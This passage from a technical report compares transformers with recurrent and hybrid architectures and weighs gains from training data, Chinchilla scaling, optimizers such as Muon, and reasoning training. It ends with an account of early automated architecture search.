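Allen-Zhu's experiments with Canon layers, the short-range mixing described earlier, also covered three recurrent designs. He trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, with the same data, depth and width, and tried two or three learning rates for each. In the table, "knowledge" averages 13 standard tests of knowledge and common sense, and "reading" averages 12 measures that mostly require finding information in a supplied text.

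| Model with 8 billion parameters | Knowledge | Knowledge, with Canon | Reading | Reading, with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 66.9 | 67.7 | 64.7 | 64.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 67.3 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| Gated linear attention | 67.6 | 68.0 | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 68.0 | 68.2 | 61.3 | 62.1 |

The recurrent models match or slightly beat the transformer on knowledge but trail it by about 3 points on reading. A simpler test shows this weakness clearly. Allen-Zhu gave each model a person's birth year, followed by unrelated text, and then asked for the year. With 500 tokens in between, transformers of all sizes were right at least 99.5% of the time, and recurrent models 72% to 98%. With 2,000 tokens, no recurrent model did better than 73%. One would expect this from a memory whose entries share space. The result also contradicts the common view that recurrent models are especially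 suited to long texts, although they do process them with little compute.

The Canon results make the recurrent designs harder to rank. Gated DeltaNet beat plain gated linear attention at every size without Canon layers, but when both had them, the two scored within 0.3 points of each other on knowledge. Most of the benefit of Gated DeltaNet's more elaborate update may therefore have been better access to the last few tokens, which the much simpler Canon layers can also provide.

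The obvious remedy for the reading problem is to keep some attention layers. Merrill and colleagues tested this with the Olmo 3 transformer. They replaced its sliding-window layers, which make up three-quarters of the total, with Gated DeltaNet layers and kept full attention in the rest. They then trained this hybrid with nearly the same recipe on up to 6 trillion tokens. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and train at about the same speed.

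The hybrid reached the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. It reached the same score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with 49% fewer tokens, a gain of about 2. MMLU scores fluctuate during training, so the loss figure is probably more reliable. Other results at this stage were mixed, with the hybrid better at mathematics but worse at code (17.1 against the transformer's 19.6). After a further training stage on selected data, the hybrid led in all the main categories, but the team had changed the data selection and batch size for that stage, so this comparison isolates the effect of the architecture less well.

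To see how the gain changes with scale, the team also trained pairs of smaller models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They fitted the usual scaling law for parameters and data, with both exponents fixed at 0.22. The coefficient of the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. If nothing else differed, the hybrid would need about 1.8 times less text, which is (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22). Under a more flexible version of the fit, the projected reduction grows from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. These projections are uncertain. At 10^22 FLOP the predicted losses are 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. The direct comparison at 7 billion parameters is better evidence, even though it used only one run of each design.

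*Every Attention Matters* (2025), a second group's report on the Ring-linear models, also found that hybrids did consistently better than pure attention when it fitted loss against training FLOP for several mixtures of linear and attention layers. At large budgets, seven linear layers for each attention layer still worked well.

Merrill and colleagues argue that a layer that needs less compute can also learn more from each token because of the kinds of computation it can perform. Attention is good at recall but bad at tracking something that changes step by step, such as the value of a variable in a program. Their version of Gated DeltaNet can track such changes, and they prove that a mixture of the two layers can solve problems neither can solve alone. They then treat language as a large collection of small tasks and argue that a network that can express more of those tasks learns more from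 the same text.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026), by contrast, concludes that even exponentially many linear layers add only marginally to what a few attention layers can do. The proofs may not conflict, since the details of the linear layer matter a great deal. Merrill and colleagues rely on an extension that lets an update reverse the sign of a stored entry, and they note that Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, an earlier model from Moonshot, leave it out. The performance of those models therefore needs another explanation.

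All these matched tests are small by current standards. The 7-billion-parameter runs used roughly 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP each, less than a tenth of Beam's training compute as estimated from its size and token count.

### What hybrids save when serving users

The memory savings when running a model are easier to establish. For a text of 32,000 tokens, Merrill and colleagues calculate that a full-attention layer using grouped-query attention needs 128 megabytes of memory, a layer with a 4,096-token window needs 16, and a Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1. A 32-layer model with full attention throughout would need about 4.1 gigabytes. Replacing 24 of those layers with Gated DeltaNet would reduce the total to 1.05 gigabytes, almost all of it for the eight remaining attention layers. Using sliding windows instead would reduce it to 1.4 gigabytes. Most of the saving therefore comes from having fewer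 full-attention layers, and the choice of replacement matters less.

The hybrid also handled long texts better than Olmo 3. On RULER, a set of retrieval tasks, it scored 76.9 to Olmo 3's 70.9 at 64,000 tokens when both used the same method to extend their context length, though it was 3 points behind at 4,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues found that sliding windows can damage long-text performance, so some of the gain may come from removing them.

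Published speed figures are harder to interpret. Ling 2.5's developers report that the model, a hybrid with about a trillion parameters, has 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2 at 32,000 tokens. As Raschka points out, this figure compares two complete systems with different numbers of active parameters, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the linear layers.

### Text diffusion

Diffusion models start with every position hidden and fill in many at once over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. During training, the developer hides a random share of the tokens and the network learns to fill them in. *Beyond Standard LLMs* lists diffusion models among the alternatives to standard language models, but the network is usually still a transformer, so under the definition used here, diffusion is mostly a change of training recipe.

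Diffusion language models are attractive because they can generate text quickly, but they have appeared to need more compute to train. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie et al., 2024) found that a diffusion model needed about 16 times the compute of an ordinary language model to reach the same loss. The comparison is somewhat unfair to diffusion models, because only an upper bound on their loss can be calculated, but it gives no reason to expect them to save training compute.

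### Developers that switched, and one that went back

Hybrids have spread quickly. Qwen3.5 models, which have up to 397 billion parameters, use three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models use Mamba-2 layers, and GLM-5.3-Flash uses Kimi Delta Attention. In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo Hybrid, describes a research trend that developers everywhere seem to be adopting at once.

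Raschka's gallery of model designs lists 15 hybrids with linear attention and 7 models with Mamba or xLSTM layers. These 22 make up less than a quarter of the gallery, which already had 93 designs in March 2026 and has grown since. Many other developers, including Reflection, use sliding windows for efficiency instead.

Pure versions of the transformer's rivals have stayed small. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that the Mamba, RWKV and Hyena models (Hyena uses long convolutions) all have fewer than 15 billion parameters.

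MiniMax, another Chinese developer, adopted a hybrid early and then abandoned it. Its MiniMax-Text-01 model mixed full attention with Lightning Attention, but M2, released in October 2025, went back to full attention in all 62 layers. Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, including in small trials. At larger scale, it had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to combine several facts to reach an answer. The team then built a narrower test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed, but couldn't be sure that the test was still a valid measure for larger models.

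Sun's other reasons concern software. Many linear designs are limited by how fast data moves through memory, even in training, so much of the chips' arithmetic capacity goes unused. They are also more sensitive to low-precision numbers, and they didn't yet work well with prefix caching, which saves the processed form of a conversation's earlier text so it doesn't have to be processed again.

At least one of those obstacles has since shrunk. Moonshot wrote a version of prefix caching for Kimi Delta Attention and contributed it to vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. Moonshot says that more than 90% of the input its service receives for coding work is already cached.

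VentureBeat reported in 2026 that MiniMax's next model, M3, would use sparse attention. A company diagram described in *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) shows a 15.6-fold speedup in text generation at a million tokens. So MiniMax did eventually give up full attention, but it replaced it with another form of attention rather than a recurrent memory.

Its experience is consistent with Allen-Zhu's results. Standard tests measure knowledge, which recurrent layers store well, but barely measure the retrieval that attention does better. It is still unclear whether the newer hybrids have fixed the multi-hop problem or only do well on tests that don't measure it. Kimi K3's strong performance on long coding tasks suggests that hybrids can work well even if the problem remains, but nobody has published a matched transformer of that size to compare it with.

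### Why the transformer has lasted

Attention's strengths only partly explain the transformer's long dominance. There is strong evidence that attention is better at retrieval, since recurrent models failed at it in matched tests even when they scored better on other measures. That advantage explains why every large model still uses some attention. But the same tests show that a network doesn't need attention in every layer, so the advantage can't account for why most layers were attention layers for so long.

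Some of the transformer's lead may come from years of tuning rather than from a better architecture. Allen-Zhu found that in two of the recurrent designs, the output gate could take up a third of the recurrent layer's parameters, and that a gate less than 1% of that size worked better when the freed parameters went to the rest of the layer. A widely used baseline had kept the oversized gate as its default for years. Still, tuning is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a few fold, since modernizing the transformer's own small components produced gains of between 1.3-fold and 2.7-fold in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

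Hardware and software also favour the established design, by making a rival slower and riskier to use rather than worse at learning. A developer whose model differs from Llama by a few lines can use existing training and serving programs with little extra work. A developer with a new kind of memory has to rewrite caching, low-precision arithmetic and much else before the theoretical savings appear. This extra work could easily decide whether developers adopt a rival that offers a 1.5-fold gain. It would not have stopped them from adopting one that offered a 50-fold gain, and the transformer itself had to displace an incumbent. The spread of hybrids since 2025 also suggests that this barrier delays a switch more than it prevents one.

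The last explanation is that architecture matters less than data and compute once a design is good enough. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia's training runs of 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, in which the choice of training text changed an average benchmark score by 3 to 7 points. In the table above, the best and worst designs are 1.3 points apart on knowledge. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different tests, but even the 3-point change is more than twice the gap between designs.

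In image recognition, convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over an image, dominated until vision transformers began to replace them around 2021. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) tested the view, held by many researchers, that convolutional networks couldn't keep up on very large datasets. Smith and colleagues trained a family of convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images, using far more compute than such networks usually got. The best one reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as published vision transformers trained with similar compute. Smith and colleagues concluded that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed network. They used published transformer results instead of retraining those models, so they could have missed small differences in either direction.

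Convolutional networks did not regain their dominance after this result. For DINOv3, a leading image model of 2025, Meta trained a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters and then distilled it into smaller networks, some of them convolutional. Smith and colleagues had themselves noted that transformers have the practical advantage of handling images and text with the same components. A design can evidently stay dominant if it only matches its rivals at the original task but is easier to combine with other systems. Convolutions have meanwhile returned as a minor part of language models. Allen-Zhu names two open models with more than 500 billion parameters each, Inkling and Marin, that added short convolutions in 2026.

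However, images may be an easier test for the transformer's rivals than language. Classifying a photograph doesn't require finding one exact fact in 50,000 words, a task at which models with fixed-size memories fail. The convolutional result supports the view that many designs are interchangeable, but only for tasks that don't depend on a mechanism some of them lack.

### Will anything matter as much again?

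To match the transformer's importance, a successor would have to reduce the training compute needed by a factor of at least 7, and perhaps by a factor of hundreds if Gundlach and colleagues are right. The best-supported rival, a hybrid, reduces it by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with scale because its scaling curve was steeper. The hybrid shows no sign of a similar advantage, since Merrill and colleagues could not distinguish its scaling exponent from that of their transformer. After several years of serious work on alternatives to attention, these results are fairly good evidence against a large gain from swapping one sequence layer for another.

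Sun thinks scaling still matters most, and expects the benefits of linear and sparse attention to emerge gradually as texts get longer and growth in computing power slows. Sun would bet on other methods for getting the same quality from fewer tokens, though Olmo Hybrid is a modest counterexample.

Another reason Allen-Zhu is sceptical of elaborate designs is that a network may be able to express a computation that training never finds, a point summed up in the phrase "existence is cheap; learnability is everything". On this view, proofs about what an architecture can compute, like those of Merrill and colleagues, are a poor guide to what it will learn. Merrill and colleagues disagree and read their results as a reason for more research on architectures.

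The strongest argument for expecting a successor to the transformer is that researchers are bad at recognizing one. Most differences between architectures disappeared in Allen-Zhu's earlier, smaller experiment, which was about the size of typical university research. Larger runs did reveal them, but the largest cost about $100,000 each. Few companies publish controlled tests, and MiniMax found that its own small trials had misled it. Researchers may therefore have already discarded a design that does better only at large scale, but this doesn't show that such a design exists.

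In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes predicts a shift to a new kind of AI, rather than just a better layer. This AI would not depend on training data for its abilities and would need very little compute to become generally capable. Byrnes also thinks that researchers quickly get close to the limit of any one approach, and takes the small gains since 2018 as weak evidence for this. The two views are compatible, since modest progress within the transformer family is little evidence of what a completely different approach could do. But Byrnes names no design in the article that would bring about the shift, and none of the rivals tested so far resembles the AI Byrnes predicts, since Mamba, xLSTM and the hybrids all learn by predicting huge amounts of text, as transformers do.

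## Gains from data, training recipes and reasoning training

Developers can improve a model without changing its architecture by changing its training text, how training uses compute, and what happens after pretraining. Patel and Han published the most direct measurement of such gains in September 2026. They combined transformers from seven different years with training text from seven different years. At their largest compute budget, improvements between 2019 and 2025 gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 for text and 3.7 for models.

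### Seven years of models and seven years of text

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The earliest text collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, consists of pages from scrapes of the whole web, selected by a classifier trained to pick out those most likely to improve a model.

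Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, varying model size at each budget to find the best balance between parameters and training text. Every model used the same tokenizer and trained on passages of 2,048 tokens. Patel and Han compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than by loss, because a model's loss is lowest on the kind of text it trained on.

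A model recipe includes the optimizer and learning-rate schedule as well as the architecture, so architecture alone probably accounts for less than the full 3.7-fold gain. The figure also excludes any gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers, because all the recipes use transformers.

Newer text was not always better. Models trained on the Pile, which combines 22 sources including medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the benchmarks consist of questions in ordinary English prose, and code and legal opinions do little to prepare a model for those. A programming test could easily have reversed the order. The 12-fold gain measures how much better the text became for these ten benchmarks.

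### Why the combined gain is 15-fold instead of 44-fold

If the gains from new text and a new recipe multiplied, the combined gain would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times. Patel and Han also measured the joint gain directly and found 1.57 times a year, with an error range of 1.49 to 1.65. Over six years, that compounds to about 15 times, with a range of 11 to 20.

The shortfall means each improvement adds much less once the other is in place. The new text alone gives a 12-fold gain, and adding the new recipe multiplies that by only 1.25. The new recipe alone gives a 3.7-fold gain, and adding the new text multiplies that by about 4. When the two orders are averaged on a log scale, the text accounts for 72% of the joint gain and the recipe for 28%.

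Small scale may be part of the explanation. A model with both improvements needs only about 7 × 10^17 FLOP to match what the 2019 combination achieves with 10^19, and some parts of a modern recipe probably help less in such a small run. The two improvements may also fix some of the same weaknesses.

Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, based on tests of all 49 combinations of recipe and text collection at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. A fixed number of points for each recipe plus a fixed number for each collection explains 88% of the variation in scores. This could still be consistent with the shortfall, because benchmark points are not proportional to doublings of compute. If gaining a few more points takes less extra compute at high scores than at low ones, gains that add up in points will fall short when converted to compute. Each combination had only one training run.

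The joint rate of 1.57 a year is about half the threefold rate that Epoch AI's Ho gives for pretraining. The experiment leaves out several possible sources of progress, including better tokenizers, synthetic text (written by AI models) and material that companies pay experts to produce. It also captures little of the gain from changes that mainly help large models or long texts. Its largest compute budget is about 50 million times smaller than those of the biggest pretraining runs, so whether the split between text and recipe holds for those runs depends on how each gain changes with scale.

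### Filtering helps less as compute grows

A small model can store only a little of its training data, so junk takes up capacity that useful data could fill. A large model has more room. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested whether filtering stops helping once models are large enough.

In one study, researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied each of five standard filters to it. The mildest filter kept about half the text and the strictest kept 2%. They then trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version for as long as further training helped, repeating the text many times if necessary. With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. With enough training, models of at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered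 sample than on any filtered version. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever benefiting from the unfiltered text.

Even text that looks worthless could help. When Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order to the training data, a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better than it had without them. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", so the model can learn that the words are related. The team expects text that looks normal but contains false statements to be more harmful, and found little of it in a brief check of Common Crawl.

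These results don't mean that developers should stop filtering now, because unfiltered text needs more compute to catch up when there is more text to choose from. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook text from one common filter after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but took about ten passes with a sample of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to an archive of 240 trillion tokens and estimate that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest current pretraining runs. The estimate is very rough because the archive is 24,000 times larger than their biggest sample.

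The gain from better text also seems to persist at budgets well above Patel and Han's. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of text collections by Li and colleagues, at budgets of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Most of the older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another, while Li and colleagues' own filtered collection gave a 10-fold gain. The 12-fold figure may well be lower at the frontier, but the gain has probably not disappeared.

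Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their 3,360-fold total for software progress since 2012 because they considered the estimates too uncertain. If data had contributed a 3-fold gain, the total would rise to about 10,000-fold, and the share due to the move to transformers would fall from 72% to 64%. With a 10-fold gain from data, that share would fall to 56%.

### Is most software progress data progress?

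Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks that better data accounts for most software progress, and credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for this. Millidge compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. The two have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Alibaba trained it on more text, including huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure.

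Millidge also points out that better data is easy to mistake for scale. A model with GPT-4's size and GPT-3's training text would probably have done much worse than GPT-4, but nobody released one, so the public saw only that a larger model was better. AI developers' spending also suggests that data matters. Surge AI and Scale AI, which supply them with training data, each had annual revenue of around a billion dollars in 2025.

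Millidge's argument rests mostly on experience in the field, and Qwen3 used more compute than Llama 2 as well as better text, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of data. Millidge proposed testing the argument by training old and new model recipes on both old and new text with the same compute. Patel and Han later ran this test and found that newer text improved results more than newer recipes did, as Millidge had predicted.

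Some of this progress is a closer fit between models and the tasks that people measure. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, where few people need a model to do well. The closer fit is a real improvement for a developer selling a coding assistant, but it is weaker evidence that the model has become better at learning in general.

Ho thinks that better data and the way gains grow with scale both matter, but isn't sure that they explain the whole rate of progress. Synthetic data and distillation can cut compute dramatically. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Yet some estimates that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

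It is hard to separate the effects of data and algorithms using published results, as a dispute over Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, shows. One of Byrnes's readers noted that Gopher used about a tenth of the compute of two open model families from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The reader took this as a sign of better algorithms. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes replied that better text could explain it, since Gopher's training collection contained about 2.1 terabytes of books and the other two had about 0.1. Nobody has trained one design on the other's text, so either explanation could be right.

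In Byrnes's rough breakdown of the 600-fold fall in cost from GPT-2 to nanochat, better training text accounts for the largest share on a log scale.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Better training text | 8 | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 | 14% |

Byrnes's factors for text and algorithms are close to Patel and Han's 12.0 and 3.7, and both comparisons start from GPT-2. But the agreement is only weak support, because Byrnes chose the factors to fit the known total. Training a model with nanochat's code on the kind of text GPT-2 was trained on would be cheap and would measure the 8-fold factor directly.

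Future gains from data may be harder to get. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that most improvements so far have brought training data closer to the quality of human experts' work, by filtering out bad text or paying specialists to demonstrate their work. Beyond that level, developers can't just collect better examples, so AI systems would have to create them. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it, partly because reinforcement learning can already produce solutions better than any that people have written. It also notes that data quality has been close to expert level in some areas for a while. If progress there hasn't slowed, the effect may be small.

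### The Chinchilla correction

One of the largest known gains from changing the training recipe came from correcting a mistake about how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published rules that put most of any increase in compute into a larger model. These rules are often called Kaplan scaling, after the study's first author. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. They demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla, and the correction is named after it.

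Gundlach and colleagues attribute the error to several features of the 2020 study. Its models were small, it did not count the parameters that turn tokens into vectors, and it used the same warm-up period (the opening phase of training, when updates gradually get larger) for every model. To estimate the cost of the error, they took DeepMind's fitted formula as correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

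N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and C is training compute. The 2020 rules set N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27. Minimizing the loss under the usual approximation C = 6·N·D instead gives N = 1.34·(C/6)^0.45 and D = (C/6)^0.55/1.34. The table applies both rules to a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023.

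| | Kaplan scaling | Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 5.8 billion |
| Training tokens | 43 billion | 370 billion |
| Error from limited model size | 0.094 | 0.195 |
| Error from limited text | 0.433 | 0.236 |
| Total loss | 2.22 | 2.12 |

For the same compute, the older rule gives a model almost nine times as large as Chinchilla scaling does, trained on about a ninth of the text. Most of that model's reducible loss comes from having too little text. Chinchilla scaling lowers the reducible loss from 0.526 to 0.431. Under optimal scaling, that loss is inversely proportional to compute to the power 0.154, so the improvement is equivalent to using (0.526/0.431)^6.51, or about 3.7, times as much compute.

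The gain grows strongly with the compute budget. The same formula gives a gain of only 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, but 3.4-fold at 10^22 and 18-fold at 10^24. Gains that grow with scale can therefore come from the training recipe as well as from architecture. The small gain at low budgets helps explain why the error lasted two years. Byrnes suggests that the error made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it required a series of expensive runs. The 3.7-fold correction makes up 16% of Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold total on a log scale.

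The 3.7-fold figure assumes that developers followed the 2020 rules until 2022 and the new ones afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which rule the developer used. The fitted constants are also uncertain. They imply about 64 tokens per parameter at this budget, while people usually summarize the DeepMind study as recommending 20.

Many developers now use far more text per parameter than either figure, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once it has users. Mohri and colleagues use a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter, based on DeepSeek-V4. Using more text makes training less efficient but saves money later, so it would appear as a decline on a measure based on training compute.

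### How much better optimizers save

For years, most developers trained language models with the optimizer AdamW. For each parameter, AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient (how a small change to the parameter would affect the loss) and of the gradient's square, and uses both to set the size of the next step. In the past two years, several developers have switched to Muon, which treats the parameters in a layer as a matrix. A few directions usually dominate the update to a matrix. Muon makes the update's size more even across directions, so the network also learns quickly in the weaker ones.

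Estimates of Muon's efficiency gain over AdamW range from about 1.1x to 2x. The most widely cited high estimate comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the compute, a 1.9x gain (reviewed in Ramani and Jain, 2026, *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*). At the low end, *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10% to 15% fewer tokens, a gain of 1.1x to 1.2x.

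Poor tuning of AdamW explains some of the high figures. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers, each tuned separately. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW setup made it twice as fast for a small model, so an optimizer that beat the original setup by a factor of two might be no better than well-tuned AdamW. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup from Muon and similar optimizers shrank as models grew, from about 1.3–1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

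If that decline continued, Muon would be useless at the frontier. But the decline may have arisen partly because Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings for their largest models from smaller ones. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found a steady gain of about 1.4 times between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but only when the learning rate and weight decay (a gentle pull of the parameters towards zero) changed with model size according to particular rules.

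A newer comparison, *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), found a gain of 1.55 for Muon and 2.01 for a modified version of it. The scaling exponent was about 0.05 for all three optimizers, which implies the same saving at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found almost no difference in exponent between AdamW and the older stochastic gradient descent.

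Ramani and Jain argue that a better optimizer can steepen the curve. They ran experiments on a simplified mathematical model in which only the last layer learns. The exponent for how loss falls with model size was 0.31 with a stand-in for Muon, compared with 0.16 with a stand-in for AdamW. They treat the relevance of this model to large language models as an open question. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives more direct evidence for gains that grow. The gain from one of its new optimizers rose to about 1.4 in larger language models, while Muon's advantage shrank.

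Muon's savings in compute don't always save time, because it does extra calculations at every step. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) tested small models and found that these calculations took up more than half the training time. AdamW was ahead on language when the comparison was by wall-clock time. That result probably doesn't carry over to large runs. Wen and colleagues note that a good implementation can keep the overhead below 10%.

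Developers of large models evidently find the switch to Muon worthwhile. The organization behind the PyTorch machine-learning library lists Kimi K2 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models trained with Muon or a variant of it, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V4. Even so, optimizers have contributed only modestly to progress. Multiplying the 1.67-fold gain from AdamW by a middle estimate of 1.5 for Muon gives a combined gain of about 2.5-fold, slightly less than one year of software progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated from past models.

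### Reasoning training

The largest recent change to training was in the stage after pretraining. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before it answers. This training relies on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or coding tasks with tests.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem, and a program finds that two of them reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning then changes the model's parameters to make steps like those in the two successful solutions more likely, and steps like those in the other six less likely. Over many problems, the model learns habits that lead to correct answers, such as checking its work or trying another approach, without anyone having to write out the solutions.

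The method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, because if all eight attempts fail, there is nothing to reinforce. Millidge thinks it started to work when it did partly because better pretraining had made models succeed often enough. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) supports this link with experiments on small models trained on puzzles. At each model size, models with more pretraining performed better after being trained on worked examples, which gave reinforcement learning a stronger starting point.

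Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the value of reasoning training in August 2025, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for a family of ordinary models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, o1 scored as well as GPT-4o would have with about nine times the pretraining compute. Across several tests and model pairs, reasoning training was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10.

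On a log scale, about half of the gain came from the training itself and half from the longer reasoning when the model answers. A tenfold gain would then be roughly a threefold gain from each, multiplied together. The longer reasoning takes extra compute every time it is used. In the Claude models that Ho and Berg examined, extended reasoning made the output 10 to 20 times longer. The training probably added less than 20% to the compute used for the original model.

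The estimate is uncertain for other reasons too. Companies don't always disclose which ordinary model a reasoning model came from, so some of the pairs are guesses. The fitted curve also doesn't account for other improvements in pretraining, which could understate the gain from reasoning. The benefit varies greatly between tasks. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit in personal writing.

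Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning training may have mattered more than the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. That is plausible if the transformer's gain was 7.2-fold, the historical estimate, but not if it was 352-fold. The comparison is also rough, because the transformer estimates use loss on ordinary text, while the reasoning estimates use scores on tests that suit reasoning training especially well.

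Later evidence supports a large effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up about when reasoning models arrived in 2024. It warns that the same speedup may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are hard to check. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model.

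Reasoning training grew quickly at first partly because it started small. According to Epoch AI's 2025 article *How far can reasoning models scale*, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every few months. At that pace, it would catch up with total training compute within perhaps a year, and could then grow only about fourfold a year. Companies publish too little about post-training to show whether this happened on schedule.

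Reasoning training is also hard to classify as progress in data or in algorithms. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that collections of checkable problems would have been of little use before developers had a way to train models on them. The training method also depends on having such problems, so any split of the credit between the two is somewhat arbitrary.

The effect of reasoning training is much easier to separate from that of architecture. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, for example, has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, the model it was trained from. A rule restricting automated researchers to known architectures would therefore have allowed them to invent reasoning training, unless it also restricted them to known training methods.

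## Automated search for new architectures

If AI systems take over more of AI research, new architectures might supply a larger share of progress, because agents can write and test far more designs than people can. So far, though, agents have mostly found modest improvements to designs people had already invented. It is hard to tell how much this is due to the agents' limits and how much to their testing ideas on small models.

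### Search before language-model agents

In automated search, a program repeatedly proposes a design, trains a small version of it, scores the result, and uses the scores to choose which designs to modify next. Small versions take less compute to test, but the method then depends on the best small designs also performing best when they are large.

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google made this approach well known in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their program generated descriptions of networks and learned which kinds scored well. It tried 12,800 designs for classifying small photographs, using 800 chips at a time, and the best had an error rate of 3.65%, only 0.09 percentage points better than a similar human design. For the Penn Treebank text collection, the program designed a new recurrent cell whose perplexity of 62.4 beat the previous record by 3.6. The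 search for recurrent cells could not have found the transformer, which human researchers introduced the following year, because it only rearranged the inside of the cell.

Later work suggested that the choice of allowed parts mattered more than the search method. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked designs at random from the same kind of list. Their best recurrent cell reached a perplexity of 55.5 on Penn Treebank, compared with 55.7 for DARTS, a leading search method. People had evidently put most of the useful knowledge into the list before the search began.

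Two Google projects then applied search to the transformer itself. The Evolved Transformer (2019) came from a program that started with the original 2017 transformer and repeatedly copied good designs with random changes. On English-to-German translation, it matched the large version of the original with 37.6% fewer parameters. Few developers adopted it, and it was not among the handful of designs that clearly helped in Narang and colleagues' shared test.

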